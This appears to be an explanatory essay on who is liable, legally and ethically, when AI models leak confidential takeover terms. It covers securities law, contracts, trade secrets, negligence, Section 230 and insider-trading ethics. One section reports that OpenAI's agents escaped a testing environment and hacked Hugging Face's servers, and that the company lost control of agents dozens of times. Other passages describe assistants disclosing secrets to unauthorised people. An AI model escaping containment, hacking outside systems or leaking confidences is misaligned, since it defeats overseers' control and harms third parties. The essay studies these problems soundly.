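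Aiding and abetting is a more promising claim in the bank variant, where the trader himself commits fraud. Suppose the provider runs the search service, and the bank warns it in May that the service is ignoring folder permissions. The provider postpones the repair, and in July the trader gets the draft and buys Calder shares. The SEC could argue that the provider recklessly kept supplying the access the trader needed. Before 2010, the SEC would have had to prove that the provider acted knowingly, but Congress added recklessness to section 20(e) that year.

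The main obstacle is showing that the provider gave substantial assistance to the fraud. In *SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012), the Second Circuit required a helper to have taken part in the wrongdoing as something he wanted to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use services open to everyone. A provider that is slow to fix its software looks more like those companies than like an accomplice. There is also no violation to aid if the buyer broke no law, as is probably true of the stranger in the training variant.

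The control provisions mostly concern the provider's own staff, such as an engineer who reads prompts and buys shares. The provider does not control the bank's trader, and its control of the assistant is not enough because section 20(a) requires control of a "person" who is liable, and software is not a person. In the engineer's case, the provider would defend itself by showing that it restricted access to conversations and checked who had read them. The Second Circuit also requires investors who sue under section 20(a) to show that the controlling person was in some sense a culpable participant, but many other courts do not.

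A section 21A penalty can be far larger than the profit. OpenJurist's *15 USC 78u1* gives the limit for a controlling person as $1 million or three times the violator's gain, whichever is greater. If the engineer made $13,000, three times her gain would be $39,000, so the $1 million limit would apply, and inflation adjustments have since raised that limit above $2.5 million. But the SEC must show that the provider knew or recklessly disregarded that she was likely to break the law, and failed to take appropriate steps to stop her. The govinfo text of the section gives an alternative ground, knowingly or recklessly failing to keep a required policy against misuse of MNPI. This ground applies to brokers and investment advisers, so it doesn't cover an ordinary provider.

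This could change if the law treated the provider as an investment adviser. Hall considers that question in the last article of his series on agentic AI. In a passage that Davis Polk quotes, he writes that the categories in securities regulation assume that humans carry out the regulated activities, in firms and under human supervision. Providers therefore have a reason to keep a human adviser between the assistant and the client. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic sells a version of Claude for financial advisers but stresses that investment recommendations remain subject to human review and approval.

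### Breach of contract and trade secrets

A contract claim is the simplest because the law firm does not need to prove anyone's state of mind. The firm must show that the provider promised to keep the firm's documents confidential and broke that promise, and that the breach caused a loss. Enterprise contracts often contain such a promise, but consumer terms may not. If the provider promised only to take reasonable precautions, the firm must also show that the precautions were inadequate.

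Proving a loss is harder, because the buyer's $13,000 came from the market, not from the law firm or the bidder, and a purchase of 1,000 shares would hardly move Calder's price. The bidder might pay nothing extra, and the law firm might then recover only a token sum. A wider leak could cost far more. If Calder has 100 million shares and rumors force the bidder to offer $51 a share instead of $50, the purchase costs another $100 million.

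Even then, the contract probably limits what the provider must pay. A firm with 500 users at $60 each a month pays $360,000 a year, and software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. Many also exclude indirect losses, and the provider would argue that a higher takeover price is an indirect loss. Such caps may not always hold. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned share offering that its own caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The bidder did not sign the contract and may not be able to sue on it unless a court finds that the law firm and the provider meant it to benefit the firm's clients.

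Trade secret law gives the bidder a claim of its own. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others don't know it. The bidder must show that the provider either acquired the secret improperly or disclosed or used it without consent, when the provider knew or had reason to know that it had a duty to keep the secret confidential. An enterprise provider that promised the law firm confidentiality would struggle to deny that it knew of this duty.

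The provider could still argue that a takeover price isn't a trade secret. The first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential legal summary from 1939, excluded information about single events, such as the amount of a secret bid. Modern statutes dropped the requirement of continuous use in a business, so this argument is weaker than it was. The provider's better defense is that it did not know it held a secret. If a model repeats a price from one of millions of documents, the provider may have had no reason to know it was revealing one. That defense is much weaker for any leak that occurs after the bidder has written to complain. In the consumer variant, the provider would also argue that pasting the draft into a chatbot with no promise of secrecy was a failure to take reasonable measures to protect it.

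### Negligence and purely financial loss

A negligence claim does not require a contract with the provider or proof that the provider knew of any wrongdoing. The claimant must show that the provider owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The bidder could cite the published leak rates and argue that a reasonable provider would have tested for this problem and fixed it.

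The last element is difficult because American courts generally refuse damages for carelessness that costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. They fear that liability would otherwise have no natural limit. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), holding that local businesses could not recover the income they lost after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. A leaked takeover price could affect even more people, including the bidder, rival bidders and everyone who sold Calder shares that week.

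Courts have made exceptions. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, although the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The work was meant to affect the restaurant, and its losses were foreseeable. The bidder could argue that a law firm buys an assistant to work for clients, so the service was meant to affect them. The provider would answer that it had never heard of this client. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that the rule about financial loss did not bar employees from suing their employer for negligence after hackers stole their personal data. *Dittman* helps the bidder more, though the employer there had demanded the data from the people who sued.

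Product liability would not require the bidder to prove carelessness, but it applies only if an assistant is a product. Almazora reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls that an open question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), discussed in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself pursue product claims against the company behind a chatbot. Those claims concerned the app's design, as distinct from the ideas it expressed. Twelve cases with similar theories are proceeding together against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). All of these cases concern psychological harm or death, so a court could accept them and still refuse to compensate a company that overpaid for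 Calder.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for any professional purpose. According to its preamble, purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. The bidder is a company and its loss is financial, so it could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on the national law of a member state. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

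### Whose agent is the assistant?

Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule covered software, the bidder could argue that the provider is liable because the assistant leaked the price while doing the provider's work. The bidder would not need to show that an engineer was careless.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent with a legal role of its own. In the email variant, that person is the lawyer. Even if courts recognized software as an agent, it would most naturally be the lawyer's agent. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic's prospectus lists as unsettled whether an agent's action can legally bind the person who deployed it.

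A provider may be an agent of the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant bring discrimination claims against the software company Workday as an agent of employers. The employers had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to Workday's tools. The discrimination laws in that case apply to employers' agents as well as to employers, and no equivalent statute covers leaks. Still, a provider that runs a bank's document searches and decides what each user may see looks more like Workday than like a company that sells a word processor.

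### Why Section 230 probably gives little protection

American internet companies often defeat lawsuits over what appears on their services by citing section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A person who posts the Calder price on a message board is the one who provided it, but when a model writes a sentence containing the price, the company that built the model seems at least partly responsible for creating the sentence.

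No appeals court appears to have decided whether section 230 covers text that a model wrote. At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the section. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok protection for videos its algorithm had recommended, because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. A company contributes more of its own when its assistant writes an answer than when its algorithm chooses a video. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued mainly from free speech and did not rely on section 230.

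A provider has a better Section 230 argument in a leak case than in most others, because if the assistant retrieves the draft and repeats its price clause word for word, the text came from the lawyer. But *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) weakens this argument. A man emailed an accusation about stolen art to the editor of a newsletter, who published it, which the man said he never expected. The Ninth Circuit held that information counts as "provided" only if a reasonable editor would think the sender meant it for publication online. A lawyer who asks an assistant to check her definitions plainly doesn't mean the draft to be published. Section 230 also offers little protection against a claim for a broken promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the same court allowed such a claim because it depended on what the company had promised to do, not on its role as a publisher.

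### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

The closest thing to a live test of provider liability is a lawsuit over hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CNBC reported that it seemed to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

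LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and seeks an injunction rather than damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, and that the agents had seized control of an internal software tool by late June. OpenAI allegedly took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 10. LASST says that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

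LASST relies on AB 316, a California law in effect since January 2026, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Under this law, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law would bar the same defense in a Calder lawsuit in California. It would not help the bidder prove a duty of care or a recoverable loss, and the provider could still argue that the leak was unforeseeable or somebody else's fault. Because AB 316 is a state rule about defenses, it cannot supply the scienter that Rule 10b-5 requires. It also does not determine whether the developer or the user should pay, since it covers both.

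California's attorney general brought a second suit on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

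Lawyers disagree about whether hacking by agents could be a crime. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires knowing or intentional access without permission. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also quotes Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, who thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it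 did not know. He argues that after several more, the next incident is at least knowing.

Kajunju's argument applies to leaks too. A provider's knowledge that assistants sometimes leak would probably not be enough for fraud, since that standard would make every provider guilty. If the provider knows that one bank's assistant is showing deal files to traders, that is much closer to what the SEC would need.

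The Calder leaks differ from the hacking in other ways. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the hacking would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". With the same substitution, accounts of the Calder leaks would describe a clumsy employee who mentioned a client's price to the wrong person, which is not an offense under *Dirks*. Breaking into a server is wrong whoever does it, but a leaking assistant often had permission to read the document and was answering a question, as its owner intended.

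OpenAI was also running its own agents in its own tests, so no customer shared the blame, but in the bank variant the bank chose which files to connect. LASST avoids the problem of financial loss by asking only for an injunction, which would do little for a bidder whose price has already been disclosed. A victory for LASST or the state would therefore make it harder for providers to deny responsibility for what their systems do, but the bidder would still face most of the same difficulties.

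### Hosting the data or only supplying the model

The provider's liability depends largely on whether it ever held the confidential information. A hosting provider stores the bank's documents or the assistant's memory and runs the searches. It has usually promised to protect the data, it can check permissions, and it keeps logs that might reveal a leak. All the private claims are strongest against such a company, and a warning from the bank would give it the knowledge required for aiding and abetting.

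At the other extreme, the bank downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own computers. The model's developer never receives the Calder draft, makes no promise about it, and cannot see or stop the leak. The bidder could argue only that the model was badly designed, or that the developer should have warned users how readily it repeats confidential material. Models differed widely in the published tests, which gives the design claim some support by suggesting that the developer could have built a model less prone to repeating such material. But if the bank's search program supplies the draft to the model along with a request for a view on Calder, the developer can reasonably blame the bank.

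Many banks use an arrangement between these two. They keep their own documents and send passages to the provider's computers, where the model writes an answer. The provider holds the text briefly and may have promised to delete it. It should be responsible for what happens to the text on its own machines, for example if an engineer copies it, but it has no way to know whether the person asking is a trader who isn't allowed to see the text.

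In the training variant, the provider's role changes, so neither description fits throughout. The provider hosts the lawyer's conversation, trains a model on it, and may then supply that model to other companies. If a stranger gets the $50 price through one of those companies' apps, that company had no warning that the price was in the weights. Only the original provider could have left the conversation out of the training data.

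### Provider, deployer or user?

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants the law to trace harm by AI agents to a responsible human or company, and hopes that an injunction would push developers to change how they build agents. His reasoning favors putting the burden on providers. Only they can change a model's training, they know from their own tests how often it leaks, and one fix protects every customer. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he wasn't sure he would go that far.

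The deployer is often better placed than the provider to prevent leaks. A bank, for example, knows which clients are planning takeovers and which employees trade, and it can cut off the assistant's access to a folder in minutes. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. If a $50,000 review of permissions would prevent the same leaks as a $5 million change to the model, the bank should do the review, and it would have less reason to do so if the provider had to pay for the leaks.

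Users have the least control over the system, but they decide whether to trade. The Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for an unforeseen result. If the lawyer's partner noticed nothing, it seems clear that he should not be. But if he recognized that the information was secret, he could have avoided the harm simply by not buying.

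The arguments from control and cost support holding different parties liable for different leaks. A deployer should normally bear the cost of wrong permissions unless the provider managed them, and a provider should bear the cost of training on documents it had agreed to leave out. The household leak is harder because the couple chose to share an account, but the provider designed a memory that could not tell them apart and could have warned them about it. Large customers and providers can divide these costs by contract, but the bidder cannot and has to rely on the general law.

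Hall thinks Congress should act soon. He expects the question for the next decade to be which system produced an outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". He compares AI agents with cryptocurrency, where regulators tried to settle the law through trial-and-error enforcement. In discussing the broker Robinhood, which lets customers connect outside AI agents, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) predicts disputes among the developer, the platform and the user. It notes that years of litigation over similar questions in crypto produced no definitive answer. A statute could also give the bidder a claim that courts applying the rule on financial loss would refuse.

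The case for relying on existing law is that contract, trade secret and negligence claims already depend on what each company promised, knew and could have prevented. Federal enforcement authorities have said that their existing powers are adequate for AI. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* suggests that prosecutors may turn more to civil statutes where a crime requires a guilty mind. For leaks, existing law works tolerably well between a provider and a customer with a negotiated contract, but badly for an outsider like the bidder. That gap is narrower than the one Hall describes, and state courts could close much of it by extending decisions like *Dittman*.

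A new statute might not make providers more accountable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2026 that the AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed. Congress has also been slow to settle older questions, such as what counts as insider trading. The House of Representatives passed bills to define it in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

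## The ethical positions

In several versions of the Calder leak, the bidder cannot legally sue anyone and prosecutors cannot charge anyone, but someone may still have done wrong. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether insider trading is wrong and, if so, why.

The household variant is a good test of their views. Suppose the couple are unmarried and have never shared confidences about work, so the lawyer's partner probably owes her no legal duty. On Saturday the assistant tells him that a company is about to offer $50 a share for Calder. He realizes this comes from her work, buys 1,000 shares at $36 on the exchange, and makes $13,000.

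### Theft from the bidder

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2026) writes in *Insider Trading on War* that insider trading "is not about fairness; it is about theft." Investors are supposed to look for information that the rest of the market lacks, because competition among them gets that information into prices. He thinks insider trading is wrong because it uses information that belongs to someone else.

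In *What is really unethical about insider trading?* (1990), the philosopher Jennifer Moore sets out the usual argument that a company can own information. On this argument, whoever pays to produce information owns it, as with a trade secret. A person who trades on it deprives the company of its exclusive use, even though the company still has the information. Moore finds the argument persuasive but limited, because it makes the trade wrong only if the owner forbids it. A company that let its managers trade on its secrets, perhaps in return for lower salaries, would not be wronged by those trades.

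Anyone who wants to ban insider trading without exceptions has to explain why the owner of the information cannot permit it. According to Douglas's *Missing the Role of Property in the Regulation of Insider Trading* (2020), Alan Strudler and Eric Orts argued in 1999 that insider trading was "wrongful conversion", roughly treating someone else's property as one's own, and denied that shareholders could consent to it. Strudler later argued in *The Moral Problem in Insider Trading* (2009) that a contract allowing such trading would be unconscionable, or grossly unfair. Douglas thinks the law already relies partly on property rights, so defendants should be able to show that the owner agreed. Without that defense, he writes, the ban looks more like a law against vice.

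The bidder gave nobody permission to trade on the Calder price, so this dispute does not help the partner. On the theft account, trading on the price is wrong even though the assistant handed it to him, just as someone who gets a neighbor's parcel by mistake, and sees the name on it, may not sell the contents. The blame on this account falls mainly on him. The designer, meaning whichever company built the assistant or chose what it could read, is more like a careless courier. In the training variant, a provider that had promised not to train on the draft would be closer to a thief, since it took the information for its own use.

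### Unfairness to the seller

Many people think insider trading is wrong just because one side knows more. Moore tests this view with a tourist who finds an antique blanket chest in a Vermont barn, knows it will fetch $2,500 in the city, and buys it from the farmer for $75. She suspects that most people would not call this unethical. The tourist may have spent years learning about antiques and may deserve to profit from that knowledge.

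On a narrower view, using information is objectionable only if the other side could not have obtained it by any amount of work. Moore answers that access is a matter of degree. A plumber knows things his customers do not, but they could have become plumbers, and an investor could have become a corporate insider. That answer is weak in the Calder case, because no choice of career would have given the seller access to this couple's account.

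In *Insiders, Outsiders, & Fair Access* (2018), the law professor Jonathan Glater argues for the test in Justice Blackmun's *Chiarella* dissent of whether other investors could lawfully have obtained the information. The partner's purchase fails this test. The stranger in the training variant might pass it, because the seller could have paid for the same chatbot and asked the same question. This seems too generous to the stranger, since few people would think to ask a chatbot about a secret bid, and the next user might get a different answer. Glater would also make insiders announce their trades in advance, so that high-speed traders could move the price first and reduce the insiders' profit. This rule would not apply to the partner, who is not an insider of Calder.

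Courts treat insider trading as deception, but Strudler points out that a silent buyer does not cause the seller's mistake. The person who sold Calder at $36 already believed no bid was coming. Strudler thinks insider trading is still deceitful because contracts to allow it would be unconscionable, but he limits the argument to clear cases involving corporate insiders.

Moore concludes that the real reason for the ban is that insider trading undermines the fiduciary relationship, in which one person trusts another to act for them. The lawyer, unlike the partner, was acting for a client, who will trust her less after the leak even though she meant no harm. If clients learn that lawyers' AI assistants repeat what they read, they may tell their lawyers less. Moore's concern therefore applies mainly to the lawyer, who put a client's secret into a shared account, and to the designer of the assistant's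 memory.

### Damage to the market

Insider trading may also harm people who never deal with the insider. For example, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell shares charge buyers slightly more than they pay sellers, and they may widen the gap if they fear trading against insiders (Hare, 2020, *Misappropriation Theory*).

Suppose 1 in 100 buyers of Calder knows about the bid. With the bid at a 40% chance of success, as before, a dealer loses $5.60 on every share sold to one of them. The dealer cannot tell these buyers apart from the others and, to break even, has to charge everyone an extra

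0.01 × $5.60 = 5.6 cents a share.

If leaks from assistants raised the proportion of informed buyers to 1 in 10, the extra charge would be 56 cents. One man's 1,000 shares make little difference, so most of the responsibility falls on the designer, who has far more control over how often an assistant leaks.

The evidence for serious harm is weak. Hare summarizes a study by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk of 103 countries with stock markets, of which 87 had insider trading laws and 38 had enforced them. Enforcement was associated with a fall of about 5% in the cost of equity, the return that companies must offer shareholders. Strudler objects that this is only a correlation, and that countries may start enforcing these laws while improving their markets in other ways. He adds that people willingly trade against Warren Buffett and Goldman Sachs, whom they know to be better informed. That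 is a good reply to worries about public confidence, but a weaker one to the argument about dealers, who will raise their prices if they notice they are losing money.

### Manne's defense

The law professor Henry Manne defended insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that when insiders buy, they push the price toward the shares' true value, so other people who sell before the news is announced get a better price. He added that the person who sold to the insider would probably have sold anyway, and that trading profits are a good way to reward the people who create value in large companies. Hare notes that Manne later argued that regulators cannot stop insider trading and that no country truly enforces its ban.

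On Manne's view, the partner helped the market slightly. With a 40% chance of a $50 bid, an accurate price for Calder is $41.60, and his purchase moved the price very slightly toward that. But if enough people bought on the leak to make the price accurate, the bidder might have to offer more or give up, even though its own work produced the information. Manne's argument about rewards doesn't justify the partner's trade, because he created nothing. People who trade on language models' answers may also push prices in the wrong direction, since those answers are sometimes made up.

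Strudler concludes that nobody can weigh the benefits of insider trading against its harms, because nobody can measure either. Some of the evidence against a ban is very weak. For example, Hare cites a suggestion that Japan's 1988 ban helped cause its stock market collapse. The suggestion rests on the lack of any other obvious cause, but the Bank of Japan more than doubled its main interest rate between May 1989 and August 1990.

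Machan, in *What Is Morally Right with Insider Trading*, defends insider trading without relying on efficiency. He thinks profiting from what friends or colleagues tell you is not wrong in itself, but is wrong if the information is stolen or the trader defrauds someone. The law professor John P. Anderson (2014) accepts that insider trading often reflects greed, but argues that contempt for greed cannot justify punishing people whose trades break no promise. The partner made no promise, so Anderson's argument implies that he should not be prosecuted. Machan's implies the same, unless using the bidder's secret counts as theft.

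### Whether the answer was wrong in itself

These theories of insider trading would barely apply to the partner if he had read the assistant's answer and bought nothing. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010), applies to the answer itself. Under her theory, a flow of information has to fit the norms of its setting in five respects: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

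The bidder told its lawyer the price in confidence, for use in her work on the purchase. On Saturday the price went to someone else, for a different purpose, without the bidder's consent. That disclosure was wrong even if the recipient never bought a share, so researchers can use the theory to count leaks in tests where nobody trades.

Nissenbaum developed the theory for personal information, but it extends fairly easily to the Calder takeover price, which is information about companies, because the norms of confidentiality in legal work are clear. The norms for a shared account with a memory are much less settled. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are right, but accepts a new flow of information if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. Telling the lawyer's partner the price doesn't meet that condition, because it does nothing for legal work.

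The theory is better at identifying a bad flow than at deciding who is responsible for it. The partner only asked a question, so the most likely candidates are the lawyer, who shared the account, and the designer, whose memory system carried the note into another conversation without its conditions.

### Loyalty to the person asking

The partner was also a user asking for advice, and a loyal adviser would normally tell him about a $50 offer. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), academics at the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties. This is a reason to treat providers, or perhaps the systems themselves, as owing loyalty to users.

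Human advisers often know things they are not allowed to tell a client. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires agents to pass on relevant information only if they can do so without breaching a duty to someone else. A banker advising the bidder should not mention the bid to a Calder shareholder. By the same reasoning, the assistant should not have told the partner the price.

Users need to know that the assistant keeps other people's confidences. Moore argues that staying silent can deceive people who trust you to look after their interests. A provider that promised complete loyalty and then had its assistant withhold useful facts would mislead its users in this way. It could avoid this by telling them about the limit beforehand.

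Silence is often in the user's interest too. If the assistant tells the bank's trader about the Calder draft, it gives him a chance to commit a crime. Silence conflicts more with the user's interest in the training variant, because the stranger could probably use the price lawfully in the United States. Lawfare reports an argument that AI systems belong to a network of relationships and have to balance duties to several people, which describes the problem well but doesn't settle it. The best reason to put the bidder first is that it shared the price on condition of secrecy, and the stranger has no claim to the price beyond having asked for it.

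### Assistants that follow the law

One proposal would leave such conflicts to the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when this helps the user and they expect to get away with it. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. They think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for existing legal models for an entity with duties but no rights and examines whether the proposal is technically feasible.

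O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values chosen by AI companies because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. On insider trading, for example, a developer who agreed with Manne might see little harm in revealing the Calder price, while one who agreed with Levine would forbid it. No institution has the authority to decide between these moral views.

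In the Calder case, however, the law itself is unsettled. The main difficulty is that the assistant may not know who is asking, what he owes the lawyer or whether he plans to trade. Legal ability is less of a problem. Lawfare notes that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, earned several A+ grades in law school exams.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an AI agent to handle unclear law. It could rely on its own reading, but that might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict what a court would decide, as federal judges do when they have to guess how a state's highest court would rule. Such predictions would be unreliable here because there are no precedents about leaks through assistants. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may sometimes have to take legal risks, but leave open how much risk is acceptable.

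The answer also depends on which laws the agent must follow. Under *Dirks*, telling the stranger the price probably breaks no American insider trading law, so an agent that followed only that law could tell him. Contract law, trade secret law or a lawyer's duty of confidentiality might forbid it. But O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to foundational laws, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and are unsure when private companies' agents should have to meet their requirement.

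An assistant would avoid much of this uncertainty by following a simpler rule and checking whether the source has allowed the disclosure. That is usually easier than predicting whether a court would call it fraud. A bank employee likewise doesn't need to understand *Dirks* to follow an instruction not to discuss a deal outside the team. A strict rule also has drawbacks. Lawfare warns that assistants may refuse harmless requests, and that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support.

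Some people at the workshop also feared that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users should have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Under that duty, the developer would share the blame if the assistant revealed the price illegally.

### A buyer who notices nothing

If the assistant had told the partner only that Calder might be worth about $50, and he had taken this for ordinary analysis, few people would blame him for buying. The accounts differ on whether anyone else would be at fault.

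| Account | Who is to blame if the buyer recognizes the leak | Who is to blame if he notices nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The buyer | Nobody, unless the designer took the information |
| Unfair access | The buyer | Nobody, though the trade may still be unfair |
| Damage to fiduciary trust | The lawyer and the designer | The lawyer and the designer |
| Damage to the market | Mainly the designer | The designer |
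| Manne's defense | Nobody | Nobody |
| Contextual integrity | The lawyer and the designer | The lawyer and the designer |
| Law-following AI | The designer, if the answer was illegal | The designer, if the answer was illegal |

Someone who unknowingly buys stolen goods usually has to return them, even though they are not a thief. By analogy, the partner might have to give up the $13,000 once he learns the truth. It is hard to say who should get it, since the bidder did not lose it and the seller would have sold anyway.

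Glater compares insider trading to poker. A player who uses a confederate to learn another player's cards is plainly cheating. The case is less clear if he learns them by accident, and even less clear if he isn't sure the information is right. The partner is further still from cheating, because he doesn't know he has learned anything secret. But his ignorance doesn't help the seller, and a dealer would lose as much to the partner as to a buyer who knew everything.

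Accounts that look only at the buyer's conduct have a weakness. If a designer made the assistant hide its sources, fewer buyers would recognize leaks, so fewer would be to blame under these accounts, but just as many secrets would get out.

### A secret that reveals a fraud

Suppose the bidder's lawyers discover that Calder has invented a third of its sales. One lawyer's email agent mentions this to an outside investor, who sells 1,000 Calder shares at $36. When the fraud becomes public, the price falls to $10. The insiders in *Dirks* wanted to expose a fraud, but nobody here decided to expose one.

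Calder has little claim to own information about its own dishonesty. The bidder has a better claim because it paid for the investigation, so on Levine's view the investor may have stolen from the bidder. Its claim to the information would not entitle the bidder to hide the fraud from the public indefinitely.

Manne's defense is most attractive in a case like this. He claimed that the Enron scandal would not have happened if insiders had been free to trade on what they knew. Hare also reports the economist Milton Friedman's argument that whistleblowers take risks for no reward, and that letting them trade would pay them while punishing the company through its share price. But the investor avoided a $26,000 loss by passing it to whoever bought his shares, and he exposed nothing. Whistleblowers can now also be rewarded without trading, since a 2010 law lets the SEC pay them 10% to 30% of the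 penalties it collects in large cases.

On Glater's view, the sale was unfair because the buyer could not lawfully have learned about the fraud. Telling everyone would have removed that unfairness. Contextual integrity leads to a similar distinction. Keeping a fraud secret serves no proper purpose of legal work, so a report to the SEC might be justified even though it breaks the norm of confidentiality. A private message to one shareholder is much harder to justify, because it only helps him avoid a loss at someone else's expense.

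The assistant could also have reported the fraud to the SEC. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would not require this, since a law-following agent has to refuse to break the law but need not report others who do. A good reason to leave the decision to the lawyer is that an assistant that misread her notes could badly damage an honest company with a single email.

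## Refusing to answer

Declining to answer keeps the Calder price secret if someone asks outright for the draft agreement and the assistant knows they have no right to see it. Most of the questions in the Calder example are less direct. The bank's trader asks for a view on the company, and the lawyer's partner asks whether it would be a sensible buy. Many people ask the same things about other companies every day, for ordinary reasons.

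### Four judgments

Before refusing, an assistant has to judge whether the information is nonpublic and material, whether someone holds it in confidence, and whether the person asking is allowed to have it.

A model's knowledge ends when its training does, so an assistant without access to the news may keep withholding the $50 price for weeks after the companies have announced it. An assistant with access can check whether the price is public, but searching for "Calder takeover $50" reveals it to the search engine's operator. If a newspaper reports that Calder is in talks, the talks are arguably public but the price is still secret and material, and an assistant that treats the whole subject as public will disclose it.

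Materiality depends on how likely the deal is and how far it would move the shares, and an assistant may have little evidence of either. It may mistake the date of a board meeting for a routine scheduling detail, or treat an unpublished electricity bill as material. But it often doesn't need to judge materiality. A bank's clients expect the bank to keep even their unimportant information confidential, so the assistant should withhold the draft from the trader whether or not the contents would move the price. Materiality matters more to the compliance officer who decides which trades to review.

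Confidentiality notices don't reliably show what is confidential. Many firms' email systems add one to every message, including lunch invitations, while a colleague's summary of a draft agreement may have none.

The judgment about the person is usually the hardest. The assistant should refuse to give the trader the price but should give it to the lawyer, who needs it to do her job. It cannot tell who is typing on a shared account. Even when it knows, its decision may depend on how the person phrases the request, so a trader who is refused can ask again in other words. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have applied contextual integrity to language models inadequately and have overlooked problems such as this dependence on wording, called prompt sensitivity.

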